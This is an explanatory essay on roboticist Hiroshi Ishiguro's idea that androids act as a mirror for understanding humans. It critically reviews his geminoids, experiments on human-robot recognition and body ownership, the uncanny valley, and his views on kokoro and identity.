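# Hiroshi Ishiguro's view that robots are a mirror for understanding humans

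## What does Ishiguro mean when he calls the robot a mirror?

Hiroshi Ishiguro (石黒浩, born 1963) is a Japanese roboticist and a professor at Osaka University. He builds androids, robots that look and move as much like humans as he can make them, and the best known is a copy of himself. For some twenty years he has said that he does this work to find out what a human being is. He called the robot a mirror in the subtitle of a book he published in 2009, and he has continued to use the image. It covers at least three claims, which require different kinds of evidence.

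As a young man, Ishiguro hoped to become a painter. Scientific American's *Android Science*, a 2006 profile, says he gave up that plan because of mild colour-blindness. In くらし塾 きんゆう塾's *人間とは何かを考え抜く* (2015), an interview for a Japanese magazine on household finance, he remembers weighing art college against the personal computers then coming onto the market, and choosing engineering. He took his doctorate at Osaka in 1991 and first worked on computer vision, trying to make a robot steer using its cameras. Then he began to study how people interact with robots, a field now known as human-robot interaction, and noticed how much a robot's appearance and movements affected the interaction. Osaka University's *Ishiguro Hiroshi*, his staff record, dates his work at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), near Kyoto, from 1999 and his current period at Osaka from October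 2002. He has worked at both ever since.

### The machines

Ishiguro's first android, Repliee R1, was a copy of his daughter, whose body he cast when she was four. Its child-sized body had room for only a few actuators (the devices that move a robot's face and limbs), so it moved jerkily. He then built adult androids. Repliee Q1expo, which visitors saw at the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi, copied the television newscaster Ayako Fujii and had 42 air-driven actuators in its upper body. Its successor, Repliee Q2, also had 42, including 13 in the head. Neither could walk, because their air compressor was the size of a refrigerator.

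The robots also could not hold a conversation for long. In *Building artificial humans to understand humans* (2007), Ishiguro and Nishio call this the bottleneck of the whole project and describe how they got around it with teleoperation: a person somewhere else speaks and acts through the robot. They gave the name "geminoid", from the Latin for "twin", to a robot that copies an existing person and is connected to that person by a network. The first, Geminoid HI-1, is a copy of Ishiguro that his team finished in July 2006. It has fifty actuators and always sits. The operator watches two monitors and talks into a microphone while a motion-capture system tracks the corners of the operator's lips and moves the robot's mouth to match. The operator clicks a mouse to make the robot nod or glance, and a server adds breathing and blinking automatically.

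According to Ishiguro and Nishio, androids are for studying human nature in general. With a geminoid, a researcher can also study what belongs to a particular person, such as personality or *sonzai-kan* (存在感), the felt presence of somebody in the room. This is possible because the operator can change while the body stays the same. Poulton (2021), in *Review—How Human is Human?*, uses the word "geminoid" more loosely, to include the copies of the daughter and the newscaster, along with later ones of a storyteller, a television personality and the novelist Natsume Sōseki.

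### The books

An early form of the idea appears in Ishiguro's 2007 アンドロイドサイエンス ("Android Science"), whose subtitle means roughly "robot research for the sake of knowing humans". The subtitle gives a purpose for the research but doesn't say what a robot is. Android science is his name for research that uses knowledge of people to help build androids and uses androids to help test ideas about people.

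Ishiguro answers the title question of his 2009 book, ロボットとは何か ("What is a robot?"), in its subtitle, 人の心を映す鏡 ("a mirror that reflects the human *kokoro*"). He gives some of his reasoning in slides from a lecture that year, *人と関わる知能システムの研究*. People treat a robot as if it were a person when they have to deal with it. Ishiguro derives from this both principles for designing machines that people can get on with and a use for robots as a test bed in cognitive science, psychology and the social sciences.

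Scholars writing in English have translated the subtitle both as "the mirror that reflects the human mind" and as "a mirror reflecting the human soul". They have to choose because *kokoro* (心) covers both thinking and feeling. A literary historian can use the word for love in a nineteenth-century novel, and a roboticist can use it for what develops in an infant. "Mind" suits an author who works with cognitive scientists, but it loses the feeling. "Soul" conveys the inner person, but it also suggests something that might outlive the body, for which Japanese has another word, *tamashii* (魂). The difference between the two Japanese words is unclear even to native speakers. The contents list of Expo '90 Foundation's *新しい人間観を探る*, a volume of discussions among Japanese scholars, includes one heading on whether *tamashii* and *kokoro* differ and another on whether anyone could build a robot with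 a *kokoro*. "Soul" fits Ishiguro especially poorly, since Poulton describes him as a materialist who doubts that people have one. "Heart and mind" would be clumsier but closer in meaning.

The phrase is also ambiguous in a way that no translation removes. *Hito*, the word for "human" in the subtitle, can mean one person or people at large, so the *kokoro* in the mirror could be that of the onlooker, the person the robot copies, or human beings in general.

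Ishiguro turned to his own case in a 2011 book, どうすれば「人」を創れるか. Poulton translates the title and subtitle as "How can one make a human? I, who became an android." The book appeared in English as *How Human Is Human?* (2020), so the English edition gives his views from 2011. The Japanese publisher opens its blurb by asking readers whether they are human, and promises that a close analysis of the time before and after Ishiguro built his double will reveal the essence of the human. The chapters move from everyday robots to remote-controlled androids, then discuss the copy at length ("Becoming an Android", "Adapting to Geminoids", "Another You"). They end with machines from which Ishiguro has removed almost every human detail: the Telenoid, a humanlike figure of no definite age or sex, and the Hugvie, a cushion to hug with a telephone inside. In the book, Ishiguro tries to learn what a person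 is, first by making a full copy and then by looking for the least that will still convey someone's presence.

Ishiguro made the claim most plainly in *Hiroshi Ishiguro* (Google Arts & Culture, 2019), an interview with the curator Maholo Uchida for an exhibition at the Barbican Centre in London. Uchida asked whether working on artificial intelligence meant working on humanity. Ishiguro replied that he saw no need to separate the two, and called the robot "a kind of mirror that reflects humanity".

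Ishiguro still holds this view in Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?*, an interview from March 2026. The word "mirror" comes from a caption the magazine wrote, but Ishiguro himself describes the idea of developing a robot and seeing whether you can feel humanity in it, "to understand what humanity is". His current robot double, much changed from earlier versions, runs on a large language model to which he has given his books and interviews. He says it speaks like him and is now cleverer than he is.

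### Three claims in one word

Ishiguro means partly that people's reactions to a robot show how they recognise a human being. In his lecture *ロボットと未来社会*, Ishiguro (2016) described a female android that he had placed in a department-store window and programmed to detect faces and smile. Many passers-by who met its eye smiled back. He had also put androids on the stage, and most of the audience told him that they had felt a humanlike *kokoro* in the androids, although the machines were only replaying simple movements and lines. The spectators must have supplied much of what they felt, and Ishiguro asks whether a *kokoro* exists objectively or is something that people imagine in one another.

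Ishiguro and Nishio explain such reactions by saying that recognition is partly conscious and partly unconscious, so somebody who knows that the figure is an android may still respond to it as to a human. An ordinary person triggers both kinds of recognition at once, but an android can trigger one without the other. HI-1's visitors had a similar experience. At first glance they thought somebody was sitting there, then they looked more closely, saw a robot and grew uneasy. The unease went away after they had talked through the android for a short while. These are the makers' impressions of what visitors told them, without a control group or a count.

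A machine may not even need a human face to seem human. Ishiguro asked Uchida to imagine that Japan's vending machines, which everybody trusts, began giving sometimes too much change and sometimes too little. He thinks people would then start to see something human in them. Nobody has tested this thought experiment, but it shows how much he thinks humanness depends on the observer.

Ishiguro and Nishio argue that because we cannot see the mechanism inside an android, we may simply believe that it is human, and that a human being can therefore be defined either by organic mechanism or by appearance. Much of the mirror idea depends on this argument, which is their answer to the objection that facts about how people recognise humans are not facts about what humans are. If appearance can define a human, then onlookers' reactions to an android count as knowledge of what a human is. A reader who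 rejects that definition can still learn from the reactions, but only about the onlookers.

Ishiguro also uses the word to mean that trying to build a human shows what we do not know about humans. Ishiguro and Nishio could copy skin so well that the android looked human in photographs, but people facing it noticed the eyes, because silicone does not reproduce their wet surface. The team had to record real people's movements with a three-dimensional tracker to decide where to put Repliee Q2's actuators. They also had to add breathing and blinking, which people overlook in each other but notice when a robot lacks them. Some of the shortfalls taught them nothing about humans. HI-1, for example, cannot walk because of the limitations of air compressors.

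In his 2019 slides *人と関わるロボットの研究開発*, Ishiguro argues that brain science and cognitive science have identified components of intelligence such as memory, calculation and inference, but that we still need to find out how they work together. He proposes to do this by building robots that can interact with people in a humanlike way. He calls this the constructive approach, which means studying a thing by trying to make it, whereas other sciences take it apart. The approach suits a subject that nobody can define, and Ishiguro told Nautilus that we have no definition of a human. His example there was the android of Sōseki, a great novelist who was violent at home. The researchers argued at length over whether the android should be violent too. Ishiguro decided against it, partly because we remember the dead by their better side and partly because no one can yet build a machine with several personalities.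 The team had to ask which Sōseki they were copying, and Ishiguro expects that a robot with many personalities would make everyone see that people have many too.

Ishiguro sometimes reverses this idea. In *ロボットメディアの将来* (2014), he writes that technology replaces human abilities with mechanical ones, and so machines grow steadily more human. In the 2015 interview, he asks what will be left of us once that replacement has gone as far as it can. Here he looks for the human in whatever machines have not yet taken over.

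The last and most literal claim is that a person who meets his own copy learns something about himself. Ishiguro writes in the 2007 paper that when he first saw HI-1 sitting still, "it was like looking in a mirror", but when it began to move, it looked to him like somebody else. His colleagues had modelled its movements on his, and people who knew him well told him that the likeness was good. He concluded that we do not know our own unconscious movements. He told Uchida that the most important thing he had learned from his double was that "we don't really recognise ourselves".

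This pleasing result rests on very little evidence, since only Ishiguro, who had ordered the robot, reported the strangeness. HI-1 also moved more slowly and less freely than he did, so some of the strangeness may have come from the robot's limitations. His acquaintances' verdict counts against that explanation, though the paper reports no test of it. Ishiguro and Nishio argue that a researcher is a useful model because he can offer insights while a new field still lacks settled methods. This is a fair defence of using his remark as a source of hypotheses.

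When Ishiguro operated the double, he caught himself restricting his own movements to those HI-1 could make. He also felt touched when a visitor touched its face, although the system sent back no sensation. "You start to feel like it's your own body," he writes in a passage quoted in Asian Review of Books' *How Human Is Human?* In the 2015 interview he adds that other people who have served as models for androids describe the same thing. In the 2016 lecture he attributes the operators' feeling to their inaccurate knowledge of themselves. Because nobody can observe himself entirely from outside, he argues, an operator will accept as his own any body that moves plausibly enough. In 2007 he had given much the same reason for the strangeness of seeing HI-1 move. If he is right both times, this ignorance can make a person's double seem unfamiliar when he watches it and feel like his own body when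 he operates it.

Ishiguro also describes other people as mirrors. In an interview excerpted in Longreads' *the dream of a perfect android* (2017), he explains that he cannot get into anyone else's brain and uses conversation mainly to clear up something in his own, then says, "Other person is just a mirror." If people already act as mirrors for one another, the android's advantage is practical, because an experimenter can change its face, movements or operator one at a time, which isn't possible with a person.

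## How can building an android teach us anything about humans?

If people talk more openly to one robot than to another, and the robots differ in both looks and movement, nobody can tell which difference caused it. Ishiguro and Nishio call this the problem of appearance versus behaviour, and they say it is why robots had contributed so little to cognitive science by 2007. Researchers had compared many kinds of robot behaviour but had left the robots' looks to industrial designers. The robots all looked like machines, which could have affected every result.

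Ishiguro's solution is a robot that looks so human that its appearance no longer interferes with experiments. An experimenter can then change either its appearance or its movement while keeping the other constant. Engineers can use the results to build a better android, which is why he and Nishio describe android science as a two-way exchange.

In practice, the separation is only partial. An experimenter can make an android's movements less human but cannot fully match human movement, because the android's air-driven actuators are slower than muscles and there are far fewer of them. Android experiments are therefore better at showing the effect of leaving out part of human behaviour than the effect of having all of it.

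### What people notice

In the mid-2000s, Ishiguro's team hid one of the Repliee androids behind a curtain, opened the curtain for two seconds and asked people to name the colour of a cloth. Nobody had told the participants about the android. According to Scientific American, 70 per cent realised they had seen a robot when it sat still, but only 30 per cent did when it made the small movements that people make without noticing. The android was the same both times, so its movement probably explains the difference. The magazine doesn't give the number of participants. It also mentions no trial with a real person, so we don't know how many people would have taken a motionless human for a robot. The test needed an android because a dummy couldn't have moved, and people would have seen at once that a film was on a screen.

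Asking people what they saw measures only conscious recognition. To study unconscious recognition, Takashi Minato and other colleagues of Ishiguro's recorded where people looked. People often look away when they stop to think during a conversation, and the participants did so with Repliee as well as with humans. The team suggested using these breaks in eye contact to measure how humanlike an android is. Scientific American's account includes no comparison with a plainly mechanical robot. If people look away from that too, looking away is just a sign of thinking and can't measure human likeness.

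Blinking is another reaction that people seldom control. *Eyeblink Synchrony in Multimodal Human-Android Interaction* (2016) reports that 27 listeners tended to blink in time with Geminoid F, an android copy of a young woman, while it talked. The effect disappeared when the android looked away. In an experiment with 30 people, the effect was stronger when they touched the android's hand.

Minato has continued this kind of work. Fujii, Wu and Minato (2026), in *Associations of Gaze and Facial Behaviors with Subjective Perceptions of Facial Expressions*, had fourteen adults talk with an android and judge how strange each of its facial expressions seemed at that point in the conversation. An eye tracker and a camera recorded their reactions over the next two and a half seconds. After expressions they judged strange, people looked less at the android's mouth and moved their own mouths more. The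 sample is small, but the design has an advantage over the curtain test because it records both a person's judgement and their involuntary reaction to the same event.

### The android without its skin

In *The thing that should not be* (2012), Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues, including Ishiguro, changed an android's appearance while keeping its movements the same. They filmed the android, Repliee Q2, doing eight everyday actions, such as waving, bowing and drinking from a cup. They then removed as much of its surface as they could to expose the wiring and metal, covered the parts they couldn't remove, and filmed the same programmed movements again. They also filmed the woman the android was modelled on. Twenty adults watched the two-second clips in a brain scanner, and the team analysed the data from nineteen of them.

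The researchers relied on repetition suppression, in which brain areas usually respond less when a person sees the same thing a second time. The size of the drop is a clue to what each area does. In part of the parietal lobe that connects seeing an action with performing it, the drop was much larger for the android than for the other two. On the left side of the brain, it was 0.81 per cent of the signal for the android, 0.42 for the woman and 0.30 for the stripped robot. On the right side, it was 0.93, 0.39 and 0.22.

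Saygin and colleagues explain this by proposing that a lifetime of experience leads the brain to expect human movement from a human-looking body and mechanical movement from a machine. The woman and the stripped robot met those expectations, but the android looked human and moved mechanically. Its movement would therefore produce a large prediction error at first and a smaller one when the clip was repeated. Doubt about which figures were robots cannot explain the result, because the participants had already seen every clip and been told. This fits Ishiguro's view that people can know a figure is an android and still, at some level, expect it to be human.

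The experiment had no figure that looked like a machine and moved like a human, so we can't tell whether any mismatch between looks and movement would have this effect, or only one that involves a humanlike body. Saygin and colleagues planned to use computer animation to find out. Their android let them match the movements exactly, but people saw it only in short grey videos, so its physical presence played no part and animation could have served much of the same purpose.

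Prediction error is also a flexible explanation. Early visual areas of the brain tend to respond more to robots than to humans. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a 2016 review, attributes this to prediction error, because robots are imperfect likenesses of people. Saygin and colleagues saw a similar extra response to their stripped robot but attributed it to simple visual differences such as contrast. If the same robot can count as predictable in one brain area and surprising in another, researchers have to specify in advance where the errors should appear.

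### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like an artificial figure better the more human it looks, until the likeness is almost complete. At that point they suddenly feel uneasy, and they like the figure again only when they can no longer tell it from a person. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley.

The uncanny valley could be a problem for android science, because people's reactions to androids that disturb them may be a poor guide to how they react to each other. But the unease can also be useful. Slight faults that people would ignore in a toy disturb them in a very humanlike figure, and each of these faults shows something they expect of a human.

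It is unclear whether Ishiguro's androids even fall into the uncanny valley. According to *Scientific American*, Repliee was lifelike enough to have escaped it, but Saygin and colleagues write that people find Repliee Q2 uncanny when they see it for longer. HI-1's visitors became uneasy and then relaxed as they talked. In *Geminoid Studies*, a 2018 collection, editors Ishiguro and Dalla Libera write that nobody has yet found clear evidence to prove Mori's hypothesis. They partly blame the methods, because Mori was writing about how people interact with physical objects, while most researchers had shown people photographs or videos.

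The same criticism applies to the scanner experiment. Its participants answered questions about what the figure had done, not how they felt, and Saygin and colleagues say they cannot establish a causal link between prediction error and the uncanny valley. A later study from Saygin's university, *Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* (2018), reports brain-wave recordings that support the prediction account. *Subthalamic nucleus detects unnatural android movement* (2017) points to a different brain area, a small structure deep below the cortex. The cause was still in dispute in 2025, when *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* described two candidates: conflicting signals from the senses, and higher-level thinking about what the figure is.

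Physical presence seems to matter. In *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind* (2014), people who watched an android on video found it creepy, and raters in a preliminary survey had thought it less conscious than a reptile. Some viewers still copied its smile, though more weakly than they copied a human's, and their unease did not affect whether they copied it. People mimicked the android more readily when it was in the room with them. This is good evidence for both Ishiguro's distinction between conscious and unconscious recognition and his insistence on using a physical robot.

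### Separating the "body" from the "mind"

For meetings longer than two seconds behind a curtain, Ishiguro's team needed a human operator to do the talking. Teleoperation also made a new kind of experiment possible. Ishiguro and Nishio call the geminoid the "body" and its operator the "mind". Researchers can change the operator. They can also add or remove parts of what passes between the two, to find out which parts people need to recognise a particular person.

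The words "body" and "mind" overstate what the equipment separates. A geminoid normally transmits its operator's voice and lip movements, which are bodily traits. Ishiguro and Dalla Libera write that operators also adapt to the robot, talking slowly to keep in time with its lips and making small movements like its own. Operating the robot therefore changes the behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

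In a chapter of the same book, Hidenobu Sumioka and colleagues describe an attempt to separate a speaker's words more cleanly from her voice and appearance. A speaker in one room decided what to say, and an actress in another repeated it in her own voice, leaving out dialect and nicknames. Geminoid F then delivered the words to a listener. The 76 participants, all women, formed 19 pairs of friends and 19 pairs of strangers, with one woman in each pair speaking and the other listening. After each of six three-minute conversations, the listener guessed which of four women was really speaking. The four included the actress and the woman whom Geminoid F copied. Neither was ever the speaker, so a listener who chose one of them had presumably judged by the voice or the face.

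The listeners were right 29 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 25 per cent. Pairs of friends did hardly better than pairs of strangers (31 per cent against 28), although Sumioka and colleagues also write that people could recognise an acquaintance when she was the speaker. On the whole, the content of a short conversation was not enough to identify someone. A text chat would have shown this more simply, since it also removes the speaker's face and voice. The android is needed only to find out whether someone else's face and voice mislead the listener.

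### Feeling the robot's body as one's own

Ishiguro's feeling that visitors were touching him when they touched HI-1 began as one operator's report, but it is now the best tested of his observations about himself. Watanabe, Ogawa and colleagues (2009), in *Body image extension induced by synchronization with teleoperated android robot*, compared it to the rubber hand illusion, in which an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in front of someone while stroking the person's own hidden hand in the same rhythm, and the person begins to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Android operators don't feel the touch on the robot, so the researchers focused on the match between the operators' movements and the robot's.

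In *Humanlike robot hands controlled by brain activity arouse illusion of ownership*, Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro (2013) also took away the operators' movements. Forty people wore a cap that recorded their brain activity and a headset that showed them an android's hands in place of their own. When a ball lit up in front of one hand, they imagined closing that hand, and a computer used their brain activity to predict whether they meant left or right. In one session the android's hand closed each time the prediction was correct, and in the other the hands never moved. An experimenter ended each session by sticking a needle into the android's left hand.

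On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the feeling that the hands were their own at 5.15 on average when the hands moved and 2.93 when they did not. Skin conductance, which rises with sweating, also reacted more strongly to the needle after the hands had moved (1.68 against 0.90, among the 34 people with usable recordings). But still hands are a weak comparison, because the operators lost both the sight of movement and the sense of causing it. Alimardani and colleagues could not rule out that some people had tensed their arms.

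Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro dealt with the arm problem in a second experiment, *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* (2016), by recording muscle activity to make sure that people kept still. Thirty-three people controlled the android by imagining a grasp in one session and by making one in another, which a motion-capture system copied. They felt more ownership when they only imagined it (4.79 against 4.07). The researchers attribute this to the robot's late response, because people who move can feel the delay between their own hand and the robot's. One participant said that the robot's hand seemed to belong to someone else who was imitating them. The difference in ratings is significant on the paper's one-sided test but would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided one. When asked directly, though, 25 of the 33 said they felt more ownership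 in the imagining session.

The number of papers makes this evidence look more independent than it is. *Effect of biased feedback on motor imagery learning in BCI-teleoperation system* (2014) describes forty participants with exactly the same average age and numbers of men and women as the 2013 experiment, so they are probably the same people.

*Non-human Looking Robot Arms Induce Illusion of Embodiment* (Aymerich-Franch, Petit and colleagues, 2017), from a separate group, confirmed that people can feel a robot's arm as their own, but with a metal and plastic robot that nobody would mistake for a human. The robot had a blue hand without fingers in one experiment, with twelve people, and a gripper in another, with nineteen. When the researchers stroked the robot's arm and the person's arm in sync, people felt the robot's arm was theirs about as strongly as with a human-looking arm. With so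 few participants, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference, but the basic illusion does not seem to need an android.

A human shape may help people learn. In *The Importance of Visual Feedback Design in BCIs* (2016), Alimardani, Nishio and Ishiguro report that when the timing and the display changed, people who had practised brain control on humanlike hands kept their skill better than those who had practised on a gripper.

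### Learning by building

These experiments use a finished android, but the constructive approach is also supposed to teach its builders something as they build. Ishiguro has an example from the theatre, which he treats as a laboratory. He told Hindell (2013), in *Android’s Equity*, that he had expected a gesture to come with the words or slightly after them. When he saw his android on stage, he realised that people start the gesture slightly before they speak. The director, Oriza Hirata, gives unusually exact instructions, such as telling a human actor to come forward thirty centimetres.

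Building an android does force people to answer such questions, because a programmer has to decide when the arm moves and when the voice starts. But Ishiguro reports no measurements, and although the order he learned from the android was new to him, researchers who filmed people talking had described it decades earlier.

In 2007, Ishiguro and Nishio were still hoping to make a more original discovery by copying a person's movements onto an android. A human body can move in many more ways than the android's 42 actuators can reproduce, so the copy leaves out a great deal. They thought that studying what remained might reveal how human movement is organised, perhaps with small unconscious movements in one layer and large deliberate ones in another.

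Minoru Asada, who worked in the same department at Osaka, also builds robots to understand people, but his robots have to learn for themselves, much as infants do. *Humanoid Science* (Asada, 2002) describes a robot with cameras for eyes, touch sensors in its hands and sensors that track the position of its neck and arms. It starts without a map of its body. When it happens to touch something as it moves around, signals from its different sensors arrive together. The robot strengthens the connections between these signals and gradually forms a map of its body's surface.

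Ishiguro copies an adult, who has already done all this learning. He gave up on a child android for mechanical reasons, but an adult also suits his question about what people respond to in the person in front of them. His engineers can make Repliee Q2 wave without finding out how a child learns to wave. Asada's method can suggest how, but a robot that learns shows only one way learning could happen. Researchers have to study children to see whether they learn the same way. Ishiguro has since come closer to Asada's approach. His 2019 slides include Ibuki, a child android, under a heading about robots and social upbringing.

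### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. Ishiguro told Nautilus in 2026 that "the Turing test is meaningless". He thinks it is easy to fool someone by text, and that text leaves out gestures, eye contact and much else that people use to interact. He also argues that the test makes no sense because we have no definition of a human.

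Ishiguro's complaint about text is fair, and his earlier curtain experiment avoided the problem by testing whether people would take a machine for a human without words. He told Scientific American in 2006 that an android might confuse people for ten seconds but never for a whole day. His argument about definitions is weaker, because Turing proposed his test so that he would not have to define thinking. If the lack of a definition makes Turing's test meaningless, the curtain test is meaningless for the same reason.

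Ishiguro now asks whether people feel a humanlike presence in a robot. People behind the curtain could be right or wrong about what they had seen, but someone can feel a presence in an android while knowing that it is a robot. The new question fits his ideas about unconscious recognition better, although its results are harder to score.

In his 2019 slides, Ishiguro proposed a goal for the field, a "Total Turing Test" that would be easier to score. Researchers would compare a robot controlled by a human operator with one controlled by a computer. They would use psychological and brain measurements to judge how humanlike each is in everything it does, and would run trials of a week or more to see whether people accept the robot as a member of society. If both robots had the same body, any difference would have to come from what was controlling it. A computer-controlled robot could not have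 kept up a conversation in 2007, but Ishiguro's own robot double now runs on a language model.

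## What has he concluded about the heart, the self and being human?

If people accepted a computer-controlled robot as a member of society for a week, they could still disagree about whether it had a *kokoro*. Ishiguro responds by asking how anyone knows that a human being has one. In the 2015 interview, he remembers a primary-school teacher telling him to think about other people's feelings. He tried, and was shocked to find that he did not know what "people", "feelings" or "think" meant.

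### Does anyone have a *kokoro*?

Ishiguro's own statements show much more clearly that he is explaining why we think other people have a *kokoro* than that he is denying they do. In the 2016 lecture, he raised the idea that people have no *kokoro* only as a question. Many accounts of his work nevertheless credit him with the view that people have no *kokoro* and only believe that others have one.

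Ishiguro starts from the philosophical problem of other minds, which is how one person can know that another has thoughts and feelings. In the Longreads interview, he calls conversation "a kind of illusion" and says that both people are guessing, and that they believe they have exchanged information because the talk follows familiar patterns.

Ishiguro bases the rest of his argument on the androids he put on stage. We can observe only how other people look, what they do and what they say, yet we feel sure that they have a *kokoro*, so imagination must be supplying something. Audiences felt the same way about the androids, which were following a script. Something can therefore give us this feeling without having a *kokoro*, and perhaps people don't have one either.

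The earlier steps are reasonable, but the last one does not follow. A wax apple that fools a shopper is no reason to doubt that real apples exist.

The audience may not even have believed that the androids had minds. In *The Sense of Someone Appearing There*, the philosopher Masahiro Morioka (2023) discusses the feeling that something humanlike is present in an object, such as a humanoid robot or a dead relative's belongings. Someone can feel their dead mother's presence in her coat without thinking the coat has a mind. Ishiguro's audience may have been describing a similar feeling.

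Each of us also knows our own mind without guessing. People with toothache feel the pain rather than inferring it from their own behaviour. Ishiguro grants this when he tells his interviewer, "All I can know is what I'm thinking." If he knows that he is thinking, he has a *kokoro*, and it would be strange if he were the only person who did. The idea that people merely believe in one another's *kokoro* has the same difficulty, because believing normally requires a mind.

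He could avoid this by giving the word a more social meaning. In his 2014 column, Ishiguro traces *kokoro*, consciousness and the separation of self from others to human sociality, and hopes that robots will help to explain them. A *kokoro* might then be like a reputation, which is real even though it depends on how other people treat the person who has it. But *kokoro* also covers feeling, and a toothache hurts just as much when no one else is around.

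Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, have argued that introspection also misleads us about our own experience. Ishiguro's belief that people don't know themselves well would fit well with this, but he doesn't use it to defend his view of *kokoro* in the lecture or the interviews.

He comes closest to a reply in a written interview, Jiang, Cheng and Ishiguro (2022), *The Blurring of the Boundaries between Humans and Robots*. He writes that nobody knows what emotions are, so we need to build robots with different emotions to understand them. He thinks that robots can simulate emotions to some extent even if we never really understand them. This defends his research but doesn't answer the objection, since nobody needs a definition of pain to know that they are in pain. Also, without some prior idea of what an emotion is, the builders could not tell whether their robot had simulated one.

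### The Telenoid

Ishiguro's interest in what people imagine led him to build a much stranger machine than HI-1. The Telenoid, which his team introduced in 2010, is about 80 centimetres tall, with white skin, a bald head and stumps for limbs. It has nine actuators, compared with HI-1's fifty. An operator elsewhere speaks through it, and it reproduces the operator's head and face movements for the person holding it. Its age and sex are undefined so that people will imagine them. In slides for a government research programme, Ishiguro describes it as a teleoperated robot that people relate to through imagination.

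He explained the theory in Asian Scientist Magazine's *What Humanoids Can Teach Us About Being Human* (2017). People recognise a very humanlike robot by carefully observing its face, movements and speech, so any fault can spoil the effect. A figure without a character of its own gives them little to check, so they imagine the rest, and he suspects they tend to imagine something good. The magazine presents that tendency as speculation, but in the 2016 lecture he had called it an experimental result, saying that people fill in missing information with positive ideas that suit them. He added that people with dementia talk to the Telenoid without fear.

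People might like the Telenoid for other reasons. It is small enough to hold like a baby, and Ishiguro told Uchida in the Google Arts & Culture interview that cuteness is very important in robotics. Not everyone imagines something good, though, and the magazine's writer thought it looked like a cross between a crash-test dummy and a cartoon ghost.

The Telenoid also has a person speaking through it. Its users may imagine the speaker's age and face, but they are right that somebody is talking to them. Their reactions are evidence of how little of a person's appearance others need to feel that person's company, but not that people will imagine a mind where there is none.

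Ishiguro concludes from the Hugvie, a cushion with a telephone inside, that a voice and a humanlike feel are enough to convey someone's presence. He says that levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell much more when people used the Hugvie than when they used an ordinary mobile phone. But hugging a cushion may be calming in itself, and comparing the Hugvie only with a phone cannot rule that out.

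Two smaller robots from his laboratory, CommU and Sota, would make a better test of the attribution view. Each is about a foot tall, and in 2017 neither could understand speech. They held scripted conversations with each other, nodding and turning to look at the person beside them to make that person feel included. Anyone who felt understood by these robots was attributing to them an understanding they did not have. *Asian Scientist Magazine* describes this as the aim of the design but gives no measurements of how often it worked.

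### Intentions and desires

In 2019 Ishiguro told Uchida that a robot without intentions and desires "cannot have consciousness or emotions". This is hard to reconcile with the view that a *kokoro* exists only in the observer's impression. Most of the audience felt a *kokoro* in the androids on the stage, although the androids had no desires. If a *kokoro* were only an impression, Ishiguro would have no reason to give a robot desires.

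One way to reconcile the two is to treat desires as a means of keeping up the impression. A scripted android can convince an audience for the length of a play, but over weeks of daily contact, people would probably notice that it never wanted anything. Ishiguro's next remark, that a robot without desires cannot become more humanlike, supports this reading. He also says the desires would come from "just a complicated computer program" that simulates human ones.

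Ishiguro said that the robot could not *have* consciousness, which is different from saying that people would not see any in it. He told *Asian Scientist Magazine* that a robot needs its own intentions and desires to understand other people's. That is a claim about how the robot works, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what onlookers think. Ishiguro likewise places intention, desire and consciousness among the functions robotics is moving towards in a chart of the field from his 2019 slides.

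He seems to hold an attribution view of how people recognise a *kokoro* and a more conventional view of what it would take to build one. The two views are compatible as long as he drops the claim that nobody has a *kokoro*, and neither view depends on that claim.

### The copy that took his identity

Ishiguro's conclusions about the self began with his failure to recognise HI-1 as himself once it moved. In 2007, he and Nishio drew a conclusion from this only about unconscious movements. By 2019 he had widened it, telling Uchida that he didn't really know his own appearance or voice either.

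These accounts don't quite match, because in the first he had no trouble recognising the robot while it sat still. The narrower conclusion is also easier to believe, since most people see their face in a mirror every day but seldom watch themselves talk. He could have learned much the same thing from a video of himself.

In his slides *コミュニケーションロボットの可能性* ("The potential of communication robots"), Ishiguro asks who possesses an identity, and whether he possesses his own. If his friends know his manner better than he does, and visitors accept HI-1 as him while he talks through it, his identity seems to depend at least partly on other people.

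Ishiguro's android HI-1 went on looking as he had in 2006 while he grew older, so he lost weight and had cosmetic surgery to match it again. In *How Human Is Human?*, he writes that he had recovered "the identity my android had taken from me". Asian Review of Books quotes this line along with his wish to stay identical to HI-1 for ever, but the reviewer allows that he may be joking.

If he means it, he is treating identity as the appearance by which other people recognise someone, which is one ordinary use of the word, as in "identity card". But the man who had the surgery was the same man who had aged. Otherwise the younger face he recovered would not have been his own. The conference organisers who addressed invitations to "Dear Copy of Prof Ishiguro" could also tell him from his copy.

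Another of his androids suggests that identity depends on more than a face. It copies Matsuko Deluxe, a Japanese television personality, who did not much enjoy meeting it at first. According to the 2015 interview, Matsuko gradually came to like chatting with it while somebody else operated it, and described it as a colleague and a kind of younger sister, but not as a double. The production staff treated it almost as a person in its own right. Matsuko and the staff presumably saw it as someone new because another person was speaking through it.

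Ishiguro has also concluded from operating his robot double that a self does not have to be in one place. In 2009 he controlled a geminoid in Linz, Austria, from his office in Japan. He told Asian Scientist Magazine that he felt he was in Austria while he concentrated and was back in Japan as soon as something distracted him. He describes this as existing in both places at once, although his account sounds more like going back and forth.

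### Many personalities

In his most recent account of the self, Ishiguro puts less emphasis on appearance. He told Nautilus in 2026 that "the ego is the collection of the personalities", and that he may have a different personality with his family, his students, his colleagues and his company. His next large research proposal is about how such an ego forms. He adds that some of what makes up a person is stored in other people. When he gets drunk he remembers nothing, but others can tell him what he did, so the memory of his experience is "in society".

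The general idea is old. The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that a man has as many social selves as there are people who recognise him. The point about memory is weaker, because someone who learns from friends what he did last night knows it from outside, as they do, and still doesn't remember it.

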